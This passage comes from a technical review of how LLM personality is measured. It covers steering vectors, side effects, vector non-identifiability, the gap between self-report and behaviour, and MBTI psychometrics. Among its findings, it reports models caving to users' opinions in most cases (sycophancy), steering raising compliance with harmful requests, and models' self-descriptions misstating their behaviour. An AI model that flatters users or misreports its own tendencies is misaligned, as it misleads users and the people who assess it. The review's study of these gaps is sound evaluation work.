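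The openness vector still changes extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changes openness. Perpendicular vectors can have overlapping effects because later layers combine directions, so two of them may both make the text more cheerful. The judge may also rate pleasant answers favorably on every trait. Either explanation fits the table, where the first four vectors mostly raise the desirable traits and lower neuroticism.

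Removing the overlap caused problems. With the perpendicular vectors, answers steered towards low openness scored about 2.8 for fluency, compared with 3.8 in the group's earlier work. Another method, which removed overlap from one vector at a time, reversed two of the vectors, so steering "up" on conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points. Checking a vector's sign after transforming it can catch this kind of reversal.

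Feng and colleagues found much smaller side effects. They held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 while varying the compassionate vector from −1 to +2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This result, which they call causal independence, covers only one pair of traits. In another test, the nervous vector raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. The calm and dependable vectors have a cosine similarity of .75, an angle of about 41 degrees, although they describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal.

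We can compare studies that use different scales by dividing the largest side effect by the intended effect. This ratio is 1.1 for Bhandari and colleagues' original openness vector in Llama and .18 for the nervous vector, although the paper on the nervous vector reports only one side effect. The two groups used different models, judges and ways of building the vectors, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. A paper that claims control needs to report the whole table of effects for the model in question. If it measures the outcome with a questionnaire, it also needs to report separate figures for the trait and the model's tendency to agree with questionnaire items.

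### Adding two traits together

If each vector carries one trait, adding two of them should produce both. Feng and colleagues found that adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors gave high scores on both traits, and that subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness. When they added the inventive and nervous vectors, inventiveness reached 87.9 and nervousness 44.8, nearly the same as with each vector alone (88.4 and 45.6).

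Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, using a coefficient of 2.5 for each vector. In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50 and stayed within 20 points of their scores when steered alone. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other dropped by more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both dropped by more than 20 points.

Adding vectors therefore works for some pairs of traits but not all. The failures could mean that the traits conflict, or that the combined vector was too long. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a sum about 1.4 times as long, and the extra length may have damaged the text. Repeating the test with the sum scaled back to the length of one vector would separate the two explanations. Some of the successes may not be due to steering, because a trait that the model already shows strongly can survive a combination even if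 its vector has no effect. Consistent with this, all 40 double failures involved two traits that were weak without steering.

### Would a prompt do as well?

A developer who wants a livelier assistant can ask for one in the system prompt. If a steering vector has no more effect than that request, it may still be convenient, but the result adds little to what we already knew about the model's ability to play a role.

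Feng and colleagues compared the methods on PersonalityBench, an independent set of about 90 situational questions per trait. With Llama 3 8B, the vectors averaged 9.60 out of 10, prompts containing a written description of the trait averaged 9.43, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61. Prompts with a single adjective averaged 8.39, but the paper reports their scores inconsistently. Their neuroticism score is 7.18 in the main results, while the appendix lists 4.77 for each end of the trait, which adds up to 9.54. The vectors' lead over the descriptive prompts is small, and their lead over the single-adjective prompts is uncertain.

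Berg and Lulla's prompt raised scores much more than steering with their features did. The dark-trait questionnaire score reached 4.66 with the prompt, compared with 3.31 with steering. On choices in invented situations, the prompt raised the score from 1.38 to 4.83, while steering raised it only to 2.15.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* made the broadest comparison and took the quality of the text into account. These are some of its results for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions, with a judge's ratings of the text from 1 to 5:

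| Method | Open-ended answers with the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector in every layer | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Applying the vector in every layer gives the best score in the first column, but a coherence of 1.7 means that the answers hardly make sense. The study therefore kept only methods with an average fluency of at least 4 for further analysis. Researchers could use a rule like this in any steering study, provided they set the cut-off before seeing the trait scores.

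For extraversion, a steering vector in a few layers equalled or beat the best prompt, both on judged answers to situations and on a classifier trained on people's essays. Prompting was generally better across the Big Five, but vectors gave finer control over intensity. With example-based prompts, nearly every answer to the situations got the top score, so the scores for "slightly" and "very" extraverted barely differed.

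Tests of general ability can also mislead. Feng and colleagues report that steering barely changed Qwen's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU (.71 without it, .70 with it). But their system adjusts the steering strength automatically, and it set the coefficients near zero for MMLU's factual questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a model keeps its knowledge while a vector is active.

In the same paper, the openness vectors also changed how often Qwen complied with harmful requests, a side effect an assessor might not think to look for. The inventive vector raised the compliance rate from 25.3 to 29.8 per cent, and the consistent vector, for the other end of openness, lowered it to 20.5 per cent.

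### Held-out situations and individual examples

New test questions may still come from the same source as the ones used to build the vector. In the persona vector recipe, one language model writes both halves of the question set. Feng and colleagues also chose their layer by its scores on the second half, so their results on those questions may look a little too good. The choice of layer made a large difference for some vectors. At a coefficient of 1, the careless vector scored 84.4 at layer 20, 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. PersonalityBench is a better test in this respect because other researchers wrote it.

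An average over new questions can still hide many failures. For the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun (not the author of the acquiescence study) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted.

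Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. A model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If $y^{+}$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^{-}$ is the other one, the effect of steering on one question is

$$\Delta m = \left[\text{logit}_{\text{steered}}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}_{\text{steered}}(y^{-})\right] - \left[\text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})\right]$$

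A negative value means that steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other. This happened for about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across question sets. It is easy to miss in the average, which is still +0.67 if two thirds of the questions move by +1.5 and one third by −1.0.

A negative value doesn't always change the answer, because the intended answer may still be more likely. The results also come from one older model, so the percentages may differ in current models. Still, the results are a good reason to report both the average effect and the share of examples that move the wrong way.

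Braun also found a way to predict which vectors will fail. Each training question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers formed well-separated groups along the vector. When the differences point in many directions, their average doesn't match any of them well, and a single vector probably can't represent the behaviour.

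### Judges that had no part in building the vector

When the same judge filters the training answers and grades the steered ones, high scores may only show that the vector reproduces whatever that judge scores highly. Feng and colleagues checked their grades with judge models from three companies. At a steering coefficient of 2, the answers steered to be outgoing scored 97.7, 97.1 and 98.0. Three human experts then rated 200 answers without knowing the coefficients, and the original judge's ratings correlated .91 with theirs on average.

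This is good evidence that people recognize the trait in the text. The correlation is probably higher than it would be for ordinary answers, because the 200 answers ranged from suppressed to strongly steered, and obvious differences are easy to agree on. Agreement about one trait at a time also can't show that the vector leaves other traits unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b grade all the answers, including its own. For three traits, they compared its grades of a third model's answers with a second judge's grades and found similar patterns. This supports using gpt-oss-20b as a judge in general, but it doesn't test whether the model is biased towards its own answers. Braun's two-choice questions avoid this problem because they need no judge.

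### Why behaviour can't single out a vector

More than one vector might pass all seven tests, so passing them doesn't show that a vector is the model's only representation of extraversion. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven prompt formats, some of which added an instruction or several examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between .07 and .86, so some were almost perpendicular, yet they steered about equally well on average.

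Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. A vector is identifiable if no vector in another direction would produce the same outputs. For a small push, the logits change approximately in proportion to it:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $o$ is the list of logits, $h$ is the activation, and $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. The null space of $J$ contains every vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$, meaning that it has no effect on the logits. If we add such a vector to $v$, then

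$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. We can also add any multiple of $v_0$, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

A small example has three activation numbers and two logits:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (1, 0, 0), \qquad v_0 = (1, 1, -1)$$

The vector $v$ raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The vector $v_0$ changes neither, because its effects cancel. Their sum, $(2, 1, -1)$, therefore changes the logits exactly as $v$ does, although it points in a different direction. We can't tell from the outputs which of the two the model "really" uses.

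The algebra is correct, but it applies only if $J$ has a null space. The number of null dimensions is the number of activation dimensions minus the rank of $J$ (the number of independent ways the activations can affect the logits). In the example, this is 3 − 2 = 1. Real models have more possible words than activation dimensions, so the size of $J$ doesn't guarantee a null space. The Jacobian also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Two steering vectors are fully equivalent only if they have the same effect on all prompts.

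### What the experiments on equivalence show

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B by counting the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama, they found between 57 and 63 such directions out of 4,096 dimensions and treated the rest as having no effect. But the directions in which activations vary aren't necessarily the ones that affect the logits. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions around their average, so if they used one activation per prompt, the method would have found a large "null space" in any model of this size. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether this space is the null space of the Jacobian.

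Its main experiment took steering vectors for five traits, including formality and agreeableness, and added a random perpendicular vector to each. The difference in classifier scores between outputs from the original and altered vectors averaged .12 standard deviations for Llama and .13 for Qwen, which the paper counts as equivalent.

But a perpendicular vector isn't necessarily in the null space. In the small example, $(0, 1, 0)$ is perpendicular to $v$, but adding it raises the second logit by 1. The random vectors in this test also had a length of 1. Unless the researchers shortened the steering vectors to the same length, the random vectors may have been too small to matter.

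The paper also compared the logits directly, this time with perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. The table shows how far apart the logits were in four of the ten cases:

| Model and trait | No steering vs. original vector | Original vs. altered vector | Original vs. random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 |
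| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 144.28 |

If the added vectors had been in the null space, the second column of numbers would be close to zero. But switching to the supposedly equivalent vector changed the logits almost as much as steering did for Qwen's formality vector, and more than steering did for truthfulness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the second column is always smaller than the third, with a ratio of about .7 for Qwen. Geometry alone would produce this ratio if the logits responded equally to every direction. The original and altered vectors are one vector length apart, while two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ lengths apart, which gives a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about .71. Llama's ratios are lower (.47 to .68), but mostly because its steering vectors affect the logits more than random ones do,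 which increases the distance in the third column.

The classifiers may have missed these differences because logits can change a great deal without making a text more or less formal. Unchanged formality would still matter to anyone who only wants to control formality, but it is a weaker result than identical outputs. The classifier results also varied across kinds of prompt. On ordinary prompts, the original and altered vectors differed by up to about .7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness.

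They also compared each steering vector with one from principal component analysis. For Llama's sentiment, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −.54), yet the classifier scores differed by only .19 standard deviations. Two vectors that hardly affected sentiment would also produce a small difference, and these effect sizes can't rule that out because they compare the vectors only with each other, not with unsteered output.

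So the experiments don't establish that steering vectors come in large families with identical effects. But a behavioural effect still isn't enough to identify one direction as the model's representation of a trait, and Braun's seven prompt formats are better evidence for this than the experiments are. This doesn't undermine the control claim, because a vector can be useful without being unique.

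Researchers could narrow down the candidates by comparing their effects question by question, since Braun found that vectors with similar average effects often differed in which questions they affected. They could also remove the part that two successful vectors share and test whether what is left of each still works. If neither does, the shared part is a better candidate than either vector. Until someone has run these tests for extraversion, "the extraversion vector" can only mean a vector that makes a particular model's answers more extraverted.

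## Checking that the trait predicts behaviour outside the test

A vector or a prompt can change how a model answers questions about extraversion, but developers and users mostly want to know what the model will do. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for the degree to which a score predicts relevant behaviour measured independently of the test. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on self-regulation, and compared the scores with behaviour in four tasks:

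- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards earn points and others lose them.
- Implicit bias: it matches names associated with different social groups to words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: it answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and later rates its confidence again.
- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer.

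Research on people predicts the direction of the association between most pairs of trait and task. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those went in the human direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, then tested which measurements predicted whether a model had been given this persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Sycophancy was a slightly better predictor with some other wordings of the persona, but the effect was always small. A self-regulation persona likewise changed the models' self-reports but not their risk-taking.

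This is good evidence that a persona can change a model's self-description without changing its choices. It is weaker evidence that the persona did not make the model more agreeable, because an agreeable person can politely keep their opinion on a moral dilemma. An assessor needs to justify the choice of behaviour to test as carefully as the choice of questionnaire items.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

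It would be unfair to expect a model's trait score to predict behaviour better than a person's does. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that trait questionnaires rarely correlate above about .30 with what people do in a particular situation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by Kocielnik, Han and others, gives a usual limit closer to .20.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is an unreliable measurement, much like a single questionnaire item. How much someone talks at one dinner depends on the company and on how tired they are. In Epstein's data, behaviour on one day was a poor guide to behaviour on another, but averages over about two weeks were far more stable. If a trait correlates $r_1$ with one act, and the acts correlate $\bar{r}_b$ with each other on average, the trait's correlation with the average of $n$ acts is

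$$r_n = \frac{r_1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,\bar{r}_b}}$$

With $r_1$ at .20 and $\bar{r}_b$ at .15, averaging 20 acts raises the correlation to .46. Fleeson and Gallagher found similar correlations in 2009, when they pooled 15 studies in which people reported their behaviour several times a day. Traits correlated .42 to .56 with average behaviour over about a week, though people rated both their traits and their behaviour, which may have raised the figures. Asking about a specific behaviour also helps. In Armitage and Conner's 2001 meta-analysis, people's intentions correlated .47 with what they did.

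A fair benchmark is a correlation with the trait score of about .2 to .3 for a single act, and about .4 to .5 for an average of many acts or for a stated intention.

Human traits predict behaviour only weakly, but that doesn't fully explain the results Han and colleagues got from the models they tested. If the true correlation were .20, a sample of 27 runs, the number they used per condition, would still show the right sign about five times in six. But they looked for associations within each model, varying only the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. These changes may barely move a model's self-report, whereas human correlations come from comparing people who differ widely. A narrow range of scores weakens a correlation, which is why height predicts weight quite well among adults in general but hardly at all among adults whose heights differ by a centimetre.

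Their results are therefore a strong reason not to read much into small changes in one model's self-report. Someone choosing between models is instead asking whether a model that describes itself as cautious is more cautious than the others.

### Items written for language models

Self-reports might also fail to predict behaviour because the questionnaires measure the Big Five, and models may have stable tendencies that human traits don't describe. Contreras tried to rule this out in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using a 300-item questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

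Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Most of the items, 240 of them, asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and factor analysis of these produced five dimensions:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request;
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement;
- guardedness: caution and refusal;
- boldness: originality and confident opinions;
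- verbosity: preambles, caveats and offers to continue.

The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. Alpha was at least .93 for every dimension, and the same five dimensions appeared in both halves of the runs.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five dimensions. Three language models rated all 2,500, though none rated responses from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

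| Dimension | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see. The models' self-descriptions mostly did not reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

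Measures that needed no raters gave a similar result. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words in a model's responses, and .35 with how often the model offered further help.

One weakness of Contreras's study, its format, could hide a real link. Besides the rating items, the study used 60 items that each described a scenario and offered four possible responses. The models' order on these items was unrelated to their order on the ratings, with an average correlation of −.07. The gap between the models' ratings and their behaviour may therefore be partly due to the rating format, since the ratings didn't match answers to another kind of questionnaire either.

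The other weakness is that most of the requests gave the models little chance to show a given tendency. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, rarely calls for caution. On the four requests meant to bring out caution, self-reported guardedness correlated .35 with people's ratings, rather than −.14. That figure is based on fewer than ten ratings per model and isn't clearly different from zero, but it is a good reason to repeat the study with more requests of that kind.

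### Correcting for noisy ratings

Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations too, so Contreras applied the usual correction for measurement error, dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. That square root is the highest correlation we could expect even if self-report and behaviour matched perfectly.

Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by splitting each model's ratings into random halves and correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, with an adjustment for the smaller number of ratings in each half. For verbosity, the reliability was .31. Correcting for the ratings alone gives

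$$\frac{.40}{\sqrt{.31}} \approx .72$$

The paper reports .71 after correcting both measures. The self-report's reliability was .994, so correcting for it hardly changes the result, and the difference from .72 comes from rounding.

A corrected correlation of .71 would be impressive, but with only 25 models it is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the observed .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by the ceiling of .56 gives a range from about −.3 to more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The reliability estimate of .994 is also generous, because it comes from rerunning the same items with the same wording. If rewording the items reduced the reliability to .60, the same data would give a corrected correlation of about .93. An assessor should therefore always report the uncorrected correlation and explain how they estimated each reliability.

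Correcting for unreliable ratings doesn't make self-reports of guardedness predictive. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, at .62, so a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at about .78, but the observed correlation was slightly negative.

The ceiling also allows a fairer comparison with people. The raters' averages cover many responses, so the relevant human benchmark is a correlation of .4 to .5. With ratings this noisy, a true correlation of .5 would show up as about .33. Contreras observed an average of .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Self-report therefore did worse than a typical human trait score would have, even after allowing for the noise.

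### When the judge agrees with the model and people don't

Responsiveness is the odd result in the table. The models' self-reports correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings, although people and the LLM judges agreed with each other at .59. A developer who used only LLM judges would have concluded that the self-report was valid.

One possible explanation is that the models and the judges share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, because they were trained in similar ways on similar text. Such a model might describe itself in those terms and also write in a way that other models recognise as responsive, while people look for something else. The correlation between self-report and judges held up when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, and rose to .67. These controls don't rule out subtler features of style that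 nobody measured.

The human ratings were also noisier, since people rated 300 responses and the judges rated 2,500. But noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because correcting for it raises the correlation with human ratings only to .26.

It is less certain that the difference between .53 and .18 is real. A significance test gave p = .042, but if an assessor ran this test on all five dimensions and there were no true differences, at least one result would look this convincing about one time in five. A more demanding check is to test whether self-report, judges and people could all be measuring a single thing with different amounts of error. If they are, the correlation between self-report and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, which is .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

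An earlier version of the paper reported a formal rejection of the single-factor explanation, but Contreras had forgotten to reverse the scores for items that counted against each dimension, including 11 of the 29 items for responsiveness. With the error corrected, the results showed only a suggestive pattern.

The LLM judges had a clearer bias on verbosity. Their ratings correlated .87 with the number of words in a response, while people's ratings correlated .44. Someone who used these judges to measure the effect of a verbosity vector would mostly be measuring length. Several judges can share the same bias, so checking that they agree wouldn't reveal the problem. The assessor has to compare at least some of the judges' ratings with people's.

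### Asking about the behaviour itself

Contreras changed the traits but still asked about general tendencies. Kocielnik and colleagues instead asked models about the behaviour they were about to measure. They based their questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. For the card task, they asked how the model intended to play that game rather than how cautious it was in general.

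The study tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task that Han and colleagues had used. Each set of questions came in two versions that described different policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The researchers scored how closely the model's behaviour followed the policy it had read about. They first put the questions and the task in one conversation, without telling the model to be consistent, and then repeated the experiment with the two in separate conversations.

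| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

(The self-report is the model's attitude for honesty and its intention for the other three tasks.)

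Within one conversation, the average correlation was .25 across all four tasks and .40 excluding the implicit bias task. The Big Five did much worse under the same conditions, with best correlations of .06 to .07 on the other three tasks. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance alone, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

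Kocielnik and colleagues treated implicit bias separately because the theory is about deliberate behaviour, and they included the bias task partly as a control where the theory shouldn't apply. Still, .40 is the more favourable of the two averages, and readers should see both.

The strong negative correlation for bias seems to imply that models with better intentions behave worse. The paper compares this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing it more. A simpler explanation may be that the model's choices don't change with its stated intentions. Suppose a model says it firmly intends to sort names without bias and has little intention of sorting them by quick intuition, then makes the same stereotyped choices in both cases. Its behaviour fits the policy it rejected and violates the one it endorsed, so the correlation is negative. The near-perfect stability of the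 behaviour (.98) suggests that something like this happened. If so, the model's self-description would be false, but its good intentions wouldn't have made it more biased.

### How an earlier answer changes a later choice

A correlation of .40 is close to the .47 between people's intentions and their behaviour. But people in such studies often act days or weeks after answering the questions, while the models' answers were still in their context. A questionnaire at the start of a conversation becomes part of the prompt for the task, so it can affect what the model does next, just as one questionnaire item can affect the answer to another. If the model has already said it intends to judge independently, an independent answer is a natural continuation. The questions alone can have the same effect, because they describe a policy that the model may take as a hint.

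The effect can be large for sycophancy. The models almost never gave way to the user when they had already answered questions about judging independently in the same conversation, but several of them gave way in 75 to 100 per cent of cases when tested in a separate conversation. Someone who asks a model about sycophancy and then tests it in the same conversation could therefore approve a model that gives way to nearly every user who hasn't asked it those questions first.

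The models' self-reports on sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two settings (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour changed. For three models, including Qwen3 235B, behaviour in one setting correlated at −.9 or below with behaviour in the other, so the conditions in which they had given way least became the ones in which they gave way most.

Honesty is the best candidate for a link that doesn't depend on priming, since .53 remained when the conversations were separate. Kocielnik and colleagues call this provisional because the two honesty policies, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites and each has its own measure of success.

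Individual models differed widely from the averages. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, at .65 and .66. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. It was the only model that clearly beat chance in the study by Han and colleagues, where 82 per cent of its associations had the same direction as in humans. That study also used separate conversations, so its result for Qwen3 now looks more like luck, although the questionnaires were different.

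Giving the models 30 personas to play made their self-reports more stable from one conversation to another, but no model that had lost the correlation between self-reports and behaviour regained it. For honesty, the correlation fell from .53 to .38. A company that gives its assistant a detailed persona may therefore get a more consistent self-description without more predictable behaviour.

An assessor could measure priming by replacing the model's test answers in the conversation with their opposites before the task begins. If the model's behaviour follows the substituted answers, the original agreement between its answers and its behaviour is no evidence of a disposition.

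### Do choices move with the stated reasons?

Researchers can steer a model and measure its behaviour directly instead of giving it a questionnaire. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a persona vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B and added it while the model played economic games. In the dictator game, the model receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with it. The game measures an amount of money, so steering must have changed more than the model's wording.

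The model's explanations changed too. In the same game, the word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer when the researchers steered away from altruism and almost never when they steered towards it. The word "kind" showed the reverse pattern.

But steering didn't always affect the model's explanations and choices in the same way. In another game, the model had caused the other player to lose 100 dollars and could offer compensation. At the highest steering strength, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of the model's altruism were three times as high as without steering, while the offers were only 50 per cent higher. Strong steering away from altruism also increased the amounts the model offered in some games, so generosity doesn't rise steadily as the model is steered from selfishness towards altruism.

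The model's answers and choices diverged more with a vector for forgiveness. As Sun and Zhang increased its strength, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but the choices in several games became less forgiving. When the other player had previously kept all the money, the strongly steered model talked about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent around 30 dollars. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player and stress what it might gain by investing.

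The amount sent is a debatable measure of forgiveness because sending money in this game is also a gamble, so a forgiving but careful player might send little. The same reversal is harder to explain in a game about punishment, where the model could pay 5 dollars to make a player who had taken too much lose 15. A forgiving player has no obvious reason to do that.

These results come from one small model, and GPT-4.1-mini both filtered the answers used to build the vectors and rated the steered answers. The sums of money are more trustworthy than the ratings because the judge only had to read off a number. The results support the claim that steering controls altruism at moderate strengths, but they suggest that the forgiveness vector mainly changes how the model talks.

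*From Representations to Behaviors* steered an 8-billion-parameter model with a single internal feature for each Big Five trait. The model read about a user's situation, reasoned about it and chose one of several pieces of advice. These are the shares of valid answers in which it chose advice typical of someone high in the trait:

| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
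| Agreeableness | .63 | .71 | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | .83 | .87 | .90 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .45 | .66 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .21 | .44 |
| Openness | .52 | .52 | .54 |

The choices moved in the intended direction for all five traits, though barely for openness, and at least 94 per cent of the answers remained valid. Checking validity matters because another method, which added a difference of average activations, raised the neuroticism score to .93, but only 14 per cent of its answers were usable. In one example, the model repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck.

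Advice to a user is only indirect evidence of how the model itself behaves, so the study also applied the same features to a test of social abilities. The extraversion feature raised the score for expressive skill from .45 to .52 and lowered the score for pursuing goals from .39 to .29. The paper interprets the overall pattern as matching human research, but it doesn't list predictions made in advance, and some changes fit that interpretation poorly. For example, the extraversion feature slightly lowered the scores for teamwork and conversational skill.

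Some of the scores probably also rest on very few questions. Organisational skill rose from .545 to .636 with the same feature, which would match a change from 6 to 7 correct answers out of 11. An assessor could make this test much stronger by specifying the expected changes in advance and using enough questions that one answer can't decide the result.

The study recorded the model's choices and whether its answers were valid, but it didn't measure whether the stated reasons changed with the choices. To find out, a researcher could remove the final choice from each answer and have people rate the reasoning alone. If a given steering strength made the reasoning sound more extraverted but didn't change the choices, a judge who read the full text would overestimate the vector's effect on behaviour.

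## Running the same tests on personality types

Most of the studies so far used the Big Five, which decades of evidence in people support. An assessor also needs to know how a scheme with weaker evidence would do on the same tests, because passing a test means little if almost any scheme can pass it. Personality types are a good comparison because psychologists have tested them in people and found poor results.

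The best-known scheme is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which Isabel Myers and her mother, Katharine Briggs, developed from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. Each of the questionnaire's four scales gives a letter: extraversion or introversion (E or I), sensing or intuition (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P). Together the letters make one of 16 types, such as ENFJ. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the questionnaire, compares a letter to being left- or right-handed, because it stands for a preference rather than an amount of a trait.

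If four-letter personality types are distinct categories, scores on each scale should fall into two groups, and people should get the same letters when they retake the questionnaire. The four-letter type should also predict things that the four separate scores don't.

### What the scales measure in people

McCrae and Costa tested the theory in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989). They compared the MBTI scores of 468 adults with Big Five scores from self-reports and from ratings by people who knew them. They found no support for two-way preferences or distinct types, but the four MBTI scales did measure aspects of every Big Five trait except neuroticism. MBTI extraversion correlated with Big Five extraversion, and intuition with openness, at about .7. Feeling correlated with agreeableness, and judging with conscientiousness,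 at between .4 and .5.

Some researchers had reported MBTI scores with two peaks, as the theory predicts. Bess and Harvey (2002) traced these reports to a default setting in the scoring software, which estimated scores using only ten points along the scale. When they used 50 points on data from about 12,000 people, most scores were near the middle. But a single peak doesn't rule out two groups. Two equally large groups with normally distributed scores and the same spread produce one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

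Whether types add anything to the scales is a separate question. Suppose $y$ is an outcome such as job satisfaction and $s_1$ to $s_4$ are a person's four scores. An assessor can fit

$$y = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + b_3 s_3 + b_4 s_4 + c_{\text{type}}$$

where $c_{\text{type}}$ is an extra constant for each of the 16 types. If an INTJ is more than the sum of four scores, the constants should improve predictions for people who weren't in the original data.

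*The Utility of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Pittenger, 1993) reviewed the literature using Messick's broad account of validity and found too little evidence for the claims people made about the test. Stein and Swan (2019) examined the theory behind the test and concluded that it conflicts with known facts, is hard to test and contradicts itself.

### Why a reliable scale can give an unstable type

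Pittenger also wrote in 1993 that up to half of people get a different type when they retake the questionnaire after as little as five weeks. According to *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, he still stands by this criticism. The scales need not be very unreliable for this to happen.

Suppose scores on a scale follow a normal distribution and the cut is at the median, so half of people get an E and half an I. Let $X$ be a person's standardised score on the first occasion and $r$ the retest correlation. The score on the second occasion is

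$$X' = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is an independent normal variable. If we plot $X$ against $Z$, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The letter changes when $X$ and $X'$ have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plot, each with an angle of $\arccos(r)$. With a retest correlation of .85 the angle is 31.8 degrees, so the wedges cover 63.6 of the 360 degrees, or about 18 per cent. The probability that the letter repeats is therefore

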